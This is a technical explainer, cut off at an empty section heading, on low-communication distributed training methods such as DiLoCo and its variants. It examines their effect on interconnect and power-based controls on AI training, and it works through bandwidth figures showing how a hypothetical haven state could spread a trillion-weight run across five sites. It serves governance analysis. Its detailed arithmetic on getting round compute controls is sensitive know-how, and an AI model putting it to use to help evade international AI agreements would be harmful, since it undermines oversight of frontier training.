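# Low-communication distributed training and what it does to network and power restrictions on AI

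## What a training run sends over its network, and why that gives others leverage

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model in several places at once while sending little data between them. In the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each place trains its own copy of the model and the copies merge only occasionally. In ordinary training, by contrast, thousands of specialised chips, usually in one building or on one campus, exchange results many times a second over very fast links. The largest installations draw as much electricity as a town.

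Those needs give outsiders some leverage. States that had agreed to limit large training runs could try to stop a run elsewhere by withholding networking equipment or by keeping any one campus from getting a large power connection. Their main worry would be a haven, a state outside the agreement that hosts training the agreement forbids or limits. Whether this leverage works depends on how much data a run has to move and how often, which in turn depends on what the chips do during training.

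### Inside a training step

A language model is a fixed series of multiplications and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, used in them. Given some text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights start out random, and training improves them in small steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the chips run some text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. In the backward pass, they calculate, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list of values is the gradient. In the third phase, the chips add up the gradients from many stretches of text, and in the fourth they adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the error.

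The gradient has one value for every weight, so it is as big as the model. A model with a trillion weights produces a trillion gradient values at each step, which is two terabytes of data if each value takes 16 bits.

A batch is the text used in one step. Avesani and colleagues give one to ten million tokens as the usual range. By their comparison, GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens was equivalent to about 26 copies of the *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long. Some later batches are much bigger. The research group Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, gives a maximum of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. A bigger batch makes the gradient more exact, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text hardly improves it. Developers therefore can't avoid frequent exchanges by taking a few enormous steps.

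### Three ways to share the work

No single chip could train a large model. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits a weight, and training needs roughly four to ten times that, because the chips must also hold gradients, intermediate results and the optimiser's running records. The best chips hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes. A large run on one chip would also take years. So developers divide the work across many chips in three ways, usually all at once.

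In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The exchange is the size of the whole model, but it happens only once a step.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself across chips. A language model is a stack of layers, and each chip holds a few consecutive ones. It passes its intermediate results to the chip with the next few layers and later gets error signals back. The messages are smaller and go only between neighbouring chips, but a chip sits idle until its input arrives.

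Tensor parallelism goes further and splits the multiplications inside each layer. Each chip then has only part of each result, and the chips must combine their parts before any of them can continue. In the standard scheme, this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Avesani and colleagues work through all three kinds of parallelism for a small model with 128 million weights on eight chips. Data parallelism needs one exchange of 256 megabytes per step, after roughly 0.6 seconds of computing. Pipeline parallelism moves about 50 megabytes each way across every boundary between stages for each portion of the batch. Tensor parallelism also handles 50 megabytes at a time, but every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Counting only the payload, data parallelism needs about 3 gigabits a second, and tensor parallelism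 needs about 270 in the forward pass.

So tensor parallelism needs by far the fastest links, and they must also be short. Light in glass fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the one-way delay over 300 kilometres is 1.5 milliseconds. In this example, that is the entire interval between exchanges, and extra capacity would not shorten the delay. Link speed matters even inside one server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that tensor parallelism across eight chips runs 10 to 30 times slower on servers that lack Nvidia's dedicated chip-to-chip switches, and advises against spreading it over more than two chips on such machines.

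Engineers accordingly keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack and use the other two methods between machines. For a run that spans distant sites, data parallelism is the natural place to start, because the sites need to talk only once a step. (A site here means a group of chips with fast links among themselves and slower links to other groups. It may be a campus, a building or a single rack.)

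### How fast the links are

Manufacturers quote the speed of links inside a rack in bytes per second and nearly all other link speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes per second per chip for the generation that includes its H100, 1,800 for the next generation, Blackwell, and 3,600 for the newer Rubin. These figures count both directions together. In Blackwell and Rubin, the fast links can join 72 chips in one rack.

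Speeds drop outside the rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), on the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta, gives a speed of 800 gigabits a second between chips across the site, and NVIDIA gives 1.6 terabits a second for each Rubin chip. For long distances, Epoch AI takes as standard 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second each on one pair of fibres. Ordinary internet lines are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 10 gigabits a second for a good business connection and about 60 megabits a second for a typical consumer's uploads.

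The table compares how long each link would take to send two terabytes, the 16-bit gradient of a trillion-weight model, once in one direction.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack, per chip (Blackwell) | 7.2 Tbit/s | 2 seconds |
| Across a building or campus, per chip | 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds |
| Long distance, one dedicated fibre pair | 51 Tbit/s | 0.3 seconds |
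| Business internet line | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Consumer upload | 60 Mbit/s | 3 days |

Long-distance fibre comes out fastest, but all the chips at a site share the fibre that leaves it, while each chip has its own link inside the building. Twenty thousand chips with links of 800 gigabits a second have a combined capacity of 16 petabits a second, about 300 times what one fibre pair carries. Distance itself adds delay, but capacity depends mostly on how much fibre someone has laid or is willing to rent out.

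### The traffic of ordinary data-parallel training

How much must each site send at every step? The crudest method would have each of k sites send its whole gradient to all the others, which costs each site k − 1 gradients. A ring does much better. Each site cuts its gradient into k equal pieces and sends one piece to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own values for that piece and passes the sum along in the next round. After k − 1 rounds every site holds one piece that contains everybody's contribution. Another k − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until every site has all of them. Each site has then sent 2(k − 1) pieces, each 1/k of the gradient:

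traffic out of each site per step = 2 × (k − 1)/k × size of the gradient

With two sites, each sends the equivalent of one gradient; with five, each sends 1.6, and with very many, the amount per site approaches 2. The number of chips at a site doesn't affect this amount, because the chips can first add up their gradients over the fast local links, leaving one combined gradient per site.

Better routing can't reduce this traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, prove this by counting the messages needed to sum a single gradient value across k sites. Each message carries a partial sum. Before any site can hold the full total, the other sites must send at least k − 1 messages to contribute their values. The remaining k − 1 sites must then each receive at least one more message. The total is at least 2(k − 1) messages, which is the number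 the ring uses. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) attributes an equivalent theorem to Patarasuk and Yuan, that under any scheme some participant must send at least 2(k − 1)/k times the data. Network switches that do the adding can roughly halve the load on the chips, but such a switch still has to receive all the data.

The bound applies to an exact sum, at full precision, at every step. A developer who wants to send less has to give up one of those conditions, as low-communication methods do.

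Training a large model under all three conditions is impractical over the ordinary internet. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek v3 this way over consumer connections. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 63 million per batch, takes about 235,000 steps. With many participants the ring factor is close to 2, so at each step every participant sends twice 671 billion values, which the calculation assumes are 32 bits each. On a 60 Mbit/s line each step would take about eight days, and the full run about 5,000 years.

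The obvious remedies don't make the plan workable. Sending 16-bit values instead of 32-bit ones halves the time to 2,500 years. Adding participants speeds up the computing but not the exchange, since each of them still sends almost two full gradients per step. If everyone had a 10 Gbit/s business line, the run would still take about 30 years at 32 bits. To finish in 100 days at 60 Mbit/s, a developer would have to cut the traffic by a factor of nearly 20,000.

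### Two levers and what they assume

One way to restrict training is to withhold interconnect, the links that carry data between AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes chips designed to communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group but at drastically reduced speed with anything outside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for the text that a finished model writes but too little for gradients. Exporting states could also refuse to sell the equipment, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests that export controls take account of the networking gear inside servers.

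Electricity also gives others leverage, because anyone who can cap the power at a data center campus can limit how many chips run there. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A load of that size needs a grid connection, permits and a lot of cooling. Sastry and colleagues count the visibility this creates among the main reasons governments can regulate AI through computing power.

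Both levers depend on a large run having to happen in one place. A cap on the links between groups of chips stops a run only if the run has to send more than the cap allows. A cap on one campus's power stops it only if the chips have to be on that campus. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governing AI through computing works better when using a lot of it requires a large data centre, and they named communication-efficient training as one of the trends making this less true. US policy had already relied on the same assumption. The reporting rule in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, covered computing clusters above a certain size only if they were in a single data centre.

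Doubts about this assumption had grown by 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it "increasingly fragile" and takes seriously the sceptic Mueller's view that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control over distributed computing infrastructure. That conclusion seems too strong. As Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips but not how many they need. A haven that can't get chips gains nothing from the technique. The doubt is about the two levers that act on how chips are arranged.

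### Three situations

How far the assumption holds depends on the lines a haven has.

A developer may have a few large campuses linked by dedicated fibre. Companies already build this way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data centres in different states that work together over a dedicated network, because the demands of large training jobs are "quickly outpacing the power and space constraints of a single facility." Such lines carry terabits a second or more, and sites that have them can often still exchange full gradients at every step, so the assumption that training happens in one place already fails for them, even without DiLoCo.

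Or it may have several medium sites on leased lines, which telecom operators rent to any large business at capacities from a few gigabits a second to perhaps a few hundred. Low-communication methods matter most here. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that his team at Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions on 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In the team's simulation of eight data centres, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits a second and the new method needed 0.84.

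The remaining case is many small sites on ordinary internet connections. Most such projects are decentralised, meaning that many independent contributors pool their chips. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from distributed training, where one operator uses several sites. The distinction matters to an inspector because a haven government that scattered its own chips over hundreds of buildings would have the poor connections of a volunteer project but would not have to deal with strangers joining and leaving. Epoch AI sees little advantage in very small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them", and a haven might want them for that reason.

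### An invented case

Suppose a haven has 100,000 H100-equivalents, split equally among five sites. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision. The haven's total is a third of Epoch AI's figure for the largest data centres at the end of 2025, and well under 1% of its count of all AI chips worldwide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of each site, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. This example leaves aside how the haven got the chips.

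The haven trains a dense model with one trillion weights ("dense" means that the model uses every weight for every token). It trains for 100 days and keeps its chips 40% busy with useful arithmetic. Both assumptions are realistic: Epoch AI has seen utilisation between 17% and 55% in known runs, and cites several large models that took about 100 days. The size of the run, in total operations or FLOP, is then

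100,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

or about 70% of what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, in 2025 the largest run it knew of.

A dense model needs about six operations per weight for each token of training text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At 6 × 10^12 operations per token, a batch of 60 million tokens takes 3.6 × 10^20 operations. The haven's chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a step lasts about 9 seconds. The whole run takes about 960,000 steps and processes about 58 trillion tokens.

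At the end of each step, the five sites exchange gradients. The gradient is 16 terabits and the ring factor for five sites is 1.6, so each site has to send 25.6 terabits. Over 9 seconds, that is about 2.8 terabits a second out of each site, and the same amount coming in.

This number could be too low or too high. It assumes that the line stays busy for the full 9 seconds, but a site can't send a gradient before computing it. To keep the exchange within 5% of the computing time, the target in Epoch AI's own example, the haven would need about 57 terabits a second. Larger batches, on the other hand, would reduce the average traffic. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. By that rule, a run of 58 trillion tokens could use batches of around 190 million tokens. Steps would then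 last three times as long, and the average traffic would drop to about 0.9 terabits a second.

The size of a dense model doesn't affect its traffic per second, because doubling the weights doubles both the gradient and the time each step takes. A mixture-of-experts model sends more, because each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, so steps are shorter for the same size of gradient. DeepSeek v3 has about 18 times as many weights as it uses for any one token. With that ratio, the same chips and the same batch, the traffic would be 18 times that of a dense model, about 51 terabits a second, which would make the model harder for the haven to split.

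A haven with dedicated fibre needs only four of the 64 channels on a single fibre pair to carry 2.8 terabits a second. If the five sites have 10 Gbit/s leased lines instead, every 9 seconds of computing requires a 43-minute exchange, and the 100-day run takes 78 years. For those lines to keep up with the chips, the haven would have to cut the traffic about 280-fold.

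## Training separate copies and merging them occasionally

Ordinary data parallelism generates network traffic because it keeps every copy of the model identical at every step. A developer can send far less data by letting the copies differ between occasional merges.

The idea comes from machine learning on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) presented federated averaging, a way to train models on the text and photos on people's phones without copying them to a data centre. Each device trains on its own data, and a server averages the resulting models. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients at every step, even though the devices held different amounts and kinds of data.

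Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed the same scheme as a way to speed up training on many machines. He proved that on convex problems, where the error has a single valley, local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of training by gradients) learns as much from each gradient as ordinary training does, while cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. For a run of 960,000 steps, like the invented haven's, that would be a factor of nearly 1,000. But training a language model isn't a convex problem, so the proof only suggests what might be possible.

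### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. One round of their method has four stages:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy for H local steps, without consulting the others, on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and sizes that weight's steps accordingly.
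3. Site i subtracts its new weights θᵢ from the old ones. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is its net change over the round. The sites exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats this average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. All sites begin the next round from the result.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward. It keeps a running total m of past average changes and computes, at each merge,

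m′ = βm + Δ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βm′)

where m′ and θ′ are the new values. Douillard and colleagues settled on β = 0.9 and α = 0.7. With β = 0 and α = 1, the formulas reduce to plain averaging of the copies.

Suppose two sites train a model with a single weight, which starts at 1.000.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| Site A ends at | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| Site B ends at | 0.940 | 0.914 |
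| Average change, Δ | 0.080 | 0 |
| Running total, m′ | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Weight after the merge | 0.894 | 0.848 |

In the first round, both sites lower the weight. Plain averaging would put it at 0.920, but momentum lowers it further, to 0.894. In the second round, the sites' changes cancel out, but the weight still falls because 90% of the first round's change remains in the running total.

The outer momentum matters a good deal. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging without it performed poorly. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) later measured the difference in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, using eight copies of a model with 512 million weights. Loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, ended at 2.87 without outer momentum and 2.76 with it, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training.

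Each site sends one value per weight when it merges, so a single merge moves as much data as a single exchange of gradients. The method reduces traffic only because sites merge once every H steps instead of exchanging gradients at every step. Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried merging those too, but this tripled the data sent and brought no significant improvement.

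### The 2023 experiment

The main test used a model with 150 million weights, tiny even then. The team trained it on web text for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, then made eight copies and trained each for another 64,000 steps, merging them 128 times, once every 500 steps. They compared the result with several ways of continuing to train a single model. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

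| Method | Computing | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, normal batch | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| One model, batch 8 times larger, exchange at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 copies, merge every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One model, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo's headline result was that it beat a large-batch run that used the same computing and time, while communicating 500 times less. The large-batch run may have been a weak baseline, because its batch of about 4 million tokens may exceed the critical batch size for such a small model. The last row shows that the same amount of computing could have produced a better model if training had taken eight times as long.

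The method also worked when training started from random weights, with perplexity only about 0.1 worse, and on models with 60 million and 400 million weights. Douillard and colleagues noted that leading models of the time were about a thousand times bigger. They hoped DiLoCo would do even better on larger models, but said this needed testing.

### Drift, missed merges and uneven data

Nothing stops the copies' weights from diverging between merges. Averaging them works because networks that start from the same weights usually stay close enough that their average is also a good model. This becomes less reliable the longer they train apart, but the effect was mild in the 2023 tests, where perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 local steps between merges than with 50.

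A site that misses a merge drifts for longer. Douillard and colleagues simulated this by randomly discarding sites' changes and letting each affected site continue from its own weights. Discarding more changes caused more temporary spikes in perplexity. But even when each site had a 50% chance of missing each merge, the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated the fibre link itself and found a similar pattern. On a toy network with 22,000 weights and four sites, missing 2% of merges made no measurable difference, and missing 10% raised the final loss by 2% to 4%. When sites missed between a fifth and a quarter of merges, the loss rose by 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long, as one would expect if drift is the cause. In the early training of a language model with 70 million weights, missing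 20% of merges raised the loss by about 2%, but Reddy ran that test only once. Both models are far too small to show how many missed merges a frontier run would tolerate, though the results are consistent with those from the larger 2023 models, in which an occasional missed merge was harmless.

Copies can also diverge because their sites hold different text. Douillard and colleagues tested this by sorting the training text into clusters of similar documents and giving each site its own cluster. The sites' changes then resembled each other much less, and training progressed more slowly at first, but the final perplexity was about the same as with randomly mixed text (15.02 against 15.08 with eight copies). This is a minor concern for a haven, since a single operator who owns all the text can shuffle it before distributing it.

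### Sending the model in parts while training continues

DiLoCo, as published in 2023, cuts the total traffic but still sends it in bursts. All the sites stop training, exchange updates the size of the whole model, and only then resume. On 10 Gbit/s lines, the haven's sites would compute for 75 minutes (500 steps of 9 seconds) and then sit idle for 43 minutes while the data transferred.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and merged the fragments at different steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites merge one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between merges, but the link carries smaller loads more often. In a model of 24 layers, sending three layers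 at a time lowers the peak load eightfold.

The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each site has already changed its own version, so it blends the two, for instance by taking the midpoint. Finally, the sites send each value in 4 bits instead of 16. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so the magnitude is rounded to the nearest power of two. The sites use full precision when they add up the values they receive.

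The team trained a model with a billion weights on up to 250 billion tokens, using two copies and H = 100. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes, and the new method exchanged 11, which is 400 times less. Merging less often reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and using shorter values reduced it by a further factor of 4. Both runs ended at a loss of 2.45. The team estimates that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training. With an infinitely fast link, it would take 6.75 hours.

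Each site needs two-thirds more memory for weights and optimiser than in ordinary training, because it has to store the last merged weights and the outer optimiser's running total as well as its working copy and AdamW's averages. Most of the extra data can be kept in cheap ordinary memory until its fragment is due to be merged. For a model of 100 billion weights, Douillard and colleagues put the extra load on the chips' own fast memory at 2%.

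The other drawback is staleness. When a merged fragment arrives several steps late, the site has already updated the weights that went into it. In tests on a model with 500 million weights, delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The team still recommended a delay of no more than 5 steps, because longer delays saved little more time, and used a one-step delay in most of its own experiments.

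A later attempt to use the overlap on its own failed. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes runs of a 1.5-billion-weight model in which the sites merged the whole model at once, five steps late. The loss jumped at each merge, and after about 900 steps training diverged, meaning the loss climbed and did not recover. With the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper, the jumps were smaller, but training still diverged after about 500 steps. Sending the model in fragments seems to be part of what makes late merges safe, presumably because each merge leaves most of the model undisturbed. An operator therefore can't assume that each of these savings will work without the others.

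### Sending only the largest changes

In 2025, Douillard and colleagues tried sending only the biggest values in a site's change, since most are close to zero. They found this significantly worse than rounding every value to 4 bits. If a site throws the small values away, a weight that moves slowly but steadily in one direction never gets its update.

Error feedback solves this by having each site save what it didn't send. In SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, a site keeps a store e of unsent change and at each merge does the following:

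e ← βe + Δ

send s = the largest values of e, rounded to 2 bits

e ← e − s

Suppose a site can send only one of two values, and that its weights change by 0.10 and 0.03 in every round. With β = 0.95, it sends the first value in rounds one to three, while the stored value for the second grows from 0.030 to 0.059 and then 0.086. In round four the stored value reaches 0.111, which exceeds 0.10, so the site sends it. Most of the smaller change is therefore sent, up to three rounds late.

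On the 512-million-weight model with eight copies and H = 15, Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the values at each merge. The loss was 2.70, close to the 2.69 of ordinary training and better than DiLoCo's 2.76. Each message shrank from about 1,020 megabytes to 17, and there were 15 times fewer of them, so each site produced nearly 900 times less data. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sparse methods, because sites that pick different weights can't easily add up their messages along a ring. In the simplest scheme, every site's whole message has to reach every other site, so traffic per site grows with the number of sites. The best share of values to send also rises with H, and was 12% to 25% with eight copies and merges every 50 steps.

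Error feedback does not combine well with DiLoCo's outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues changed standard DiLoCo to send only the large values, quality fell sharply, with or without error feedback. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large changes until these dominate. SparseLoCo therefore drops the shared momentum, and each site's store of unsent change does a similar job. With 16 copies of a model with 2 billion weights and H = 50, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the use of SparseLoCo on a model 36 times larger.

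DeMo applies error feedback without reducing how often the sites communicate. In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) let each group of chips build up its own momentum, convert it block by block with the transform used in JPEG images, and send only the largest components at every step. Each group then subtracts what it has sent from its momentum. Without the subtraction, the same components were selected repeatedly, so successive updates were nearly alike and training suffered. With it, a model of 300 million weights needed 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, and one of a billion weights needed 55 instead of 2,417, with test scores as good as those of ordinary training. Sarfi and colleagues reported a less favourable result, with a loss of 2.83 for DeMo against 2.69. The difference may lie in the baselines, since Peng and colleagues used recommended learning rates for their main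 ordinary runs because tuning them over a full run was too expensive. For a haven, the larger drawback is that DeMo still needs an exchange at every step, so network delays hold up training each time.

With error feedback, Sarfi and colleagues saw no penalty from using 2 bits per value, but using 1 bit raised the loss from 2.70 to 4.79. Reddy's toy network, which had no error feedback, needed about 5 bits. Its penalty was 0.4% at 5 bits, 1.8% at 4 and 5.2% at 3. One bit was enough for the 70-million-weight language model early in training, when it was far from its final quality. Reddy concludes only that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits.

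Rounding errors also accumulated in the toy network. In the simulation, a central hub kept the exact merged weights but sent the sites rounded updates, so the sites' copies drifted away from the hub's. At 4 bits, the penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 merges to 86% after 640. It disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded updates to its own weights. This fix has no drawback, but operators might miss the problem in short tests.

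### Merging without waiting for every site

In all these methods, every site must merge at the same point in training, so a slow or broken site holds up the rest. Researchers have long tried to let machines contribute whenever they are ready, but language models are sensitive to the stale updates this produces. In *Making Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent Work for Transformers* (2019), a translation model trained with gradients three steps old on average never scored above zero. Merging whole rounds of training tolerates stale updates better, but *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (2024) found that outer momentum, which is so valuable in DiLoCo, helped much less when sites merged at different times.

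Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is the most developed attempt so far. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) describes how each copy reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment of the model is due for merging, the syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of copies, the quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. It then allows a short grace period, up to about one training step, for other copies to join. The syncer collects the fragment from the participating copies, merges the versions and sends the result to all copies. The copies keep training throughout and install the new fragment when it arrives.

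The copies will have done different amounts of work by then, so the syncer weights each contribution:

weight = tokens processed since the last merge × tokens per step

A slow site that completed half as many steps of normal size gets half the weight. A site that completed every step but with half-sized batches, perhaps because half its chips were down, gets a quarter of the weight, because it processed half the data and its steps were noisier. An absent site gets zero weight. After a long absence, a site copies the current model weights and AdamW averages from a healthy site before rejoining.

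The team also had to adjust how the syncer averages the copies' changes. These changes were almost at right angles to each other, so their average was much shorter than any one of them (a quarter of the length with 16 copies). The syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for everything except the layer that converts tokens into numbers. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-weight model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7% to 54.5%.

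A test with two types of Google's TPU chips showed that, without a grace period, stale or lopsided merging can seriously damage the model even when every chip is busy. The slowest copies ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight copies, the copies spent 84% of the time on useful work. With a quorum of one and no grace period, they were never idle, but the syncer usually merged one copy at a time, and average scores fell from 54.4% to 51.4% on text and from 37.6% to 25.7% on images. Adding the grace period raised the scores to 55.3% and 37.0% without any idle time.

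To test failures, the team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Training with eight copies kept 88% of the system's time useful, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue with fewer chips after each failure. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures, scored within half a percentage point of one trained the ordinary way without failures. This implies that cutting off one site's network connection or power would slow such a run but not stop it.

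On quality without failures, the team compared eight copies with ordinary training at three sizes:

| Weights and training text | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 26 billion tokens | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 5 billion, 72 billion tokens | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9 billion, 141 billion tokens | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

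The team describes these results as matching, which seems fair for text, but the decoupled models did slightly worse on images at every size. Two mixture-of-experts models, with 2.8 and 3.8 billion weights active per token, also performed about as well as their ordinary counterparts.

The 12-billion-weight run that Douillard reports tested speed across four US regions. One copy of the model was in the Midwest, two were in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Steps took about as long as they did with all eight copies in the same data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same lines was more than 10 times slower. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the test, which a developer planning a large ordinary run would do. It gives no benchmark scores for this model, so the largest model with evidence on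 quality has 9 billion weights.

The simulated drop from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second was for a 5-billion-weight model with one-second training steps and chips computing 95% of the time. Merging less often and spreading the transfers over time cut the requirement to 3.3 gigabits a second with 16-bit values, and rounding those values to four bits cut it by another factor of four. In the team's tests, rounding to four bits raised the loss by 0.09%, while rounding to two bits raised it by 32%. Two bits had been enough for SparseLoCo, where each site stores its rounding errors and sends them later.

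### The haven's traffic after these savings

The haven's five sites can each train a full copy of the trillion-weight model. Each site takes a fifth of the 60-million-token batch, so a local step still lasts 9 seconds. With H = 100, the sites merge each part of the model every 15 minutes, or about 9,600 times during the run. At 4 bits per value, a site's change is 4 terabits. Multiplying by the ring factor of 1.6 gives 6.4 terabits per merge. Sending this over 900 seconds requires about 7 gigabits a second, 400 times less than before.

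| Method | Average traffic out of each site |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2,800 Gbit/s |
| Merge every 100 steps, 16-bit values | 28 Gbit/s |
| Merge every 100 steps, 4-bit values | 7 Gbit/s |
| Merge every 100 steps, largest 3% of values at 2 bits | 1.2 Gbit/s |

The last row uses the message size Sarfi and colleagues measured and assumes every message is sent in full to all five sites. At H = 100 the haven would probably need to send more than 3% of the values, so its saving over the 4-bit version would be smaller than the table shows.

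Seven gigabits a second fits on a 10 Gbit/s leased line only if the traffic is steady. If the sites sent the whole model at once, they would wait nearly 11 minutes after every 15 minutes of computing. If they divide it into 15 or more equal parts, each part can be sent within the recommended limit of five steps, or 45 seconds. The extra memory is no obstacle, because the last merged weights and the running total take up 8 terabytes per site at 32 bits a value, or 400 megabytes for each of the site's 20,000 chips.

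The figure also assumes that sites use 4-bit values both to send their changes and to return the totals. Sites that add up the changes at full precision must therefore round the totals again before returning them. If they returned the totals at 16 bits, the average would be about 18 gigabits a second, too much for one such line.

A mixture-of-experts model would be harder to fit. With DeepSeek v3's ratio of total to active weights, the same savings cut traffic from 51 terabits a second to about 130 gigabits. To use 10 Gbit/s lines, the haven would have to merge about once every 1,300 steps. Douillard and colleagues found only a mild loss of quality when merging every 1,000 steps, but they tested a model with 150 million weights.

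## Splitting the model across sites, and spreading out reinforcement learning

Merging copies cuts the traffic, but every site still has to hold the whole model and everything the optimiser records about it. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe the usual arrangement: the chips compute with 16-bit weights but apply each update to a more exact 32-bit master copy, and AdamW's two running averages take 32 bits each. For every weight, that makes

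2 bytes (working copy) + 4 (master copy) + 8 (running averages) = 14 bytes

or 16 if the chips also store a 16-bit gradient for the whole model.

Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes in total. At 14 bytes per weight, they can hold a model of about 90 billion weights, though somewhat fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up memory.

The haven's sites are much bigger than that. Its trillion-weight model needs 14 to 16 terabytes of memory, plus 8 for the extra data that Streaming DiLoCo keeps. Each site's 20,000 chips have 1,600 terabytes, so a full copy uses about 1.5% of that, and roughly 300 H100s could hold one. Memory only constrains operators with much smaller sites, so it could be a basis for a cluster threshold, the size above which an operator must register a group of chips.

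An operator with small sites could train a smaller model on more text, using somewhat more computing, or divide the model itself between sites. The usual method of dividing a model inside a data centre doesn't work between sites, because each chip stores a slice of every layer and fetches the rest when it needs it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) identifies that traffic as the main reason large runs need fast links. Researchers have instead tried putting different layers, or different experts, at different sites.

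### Layers at different sites

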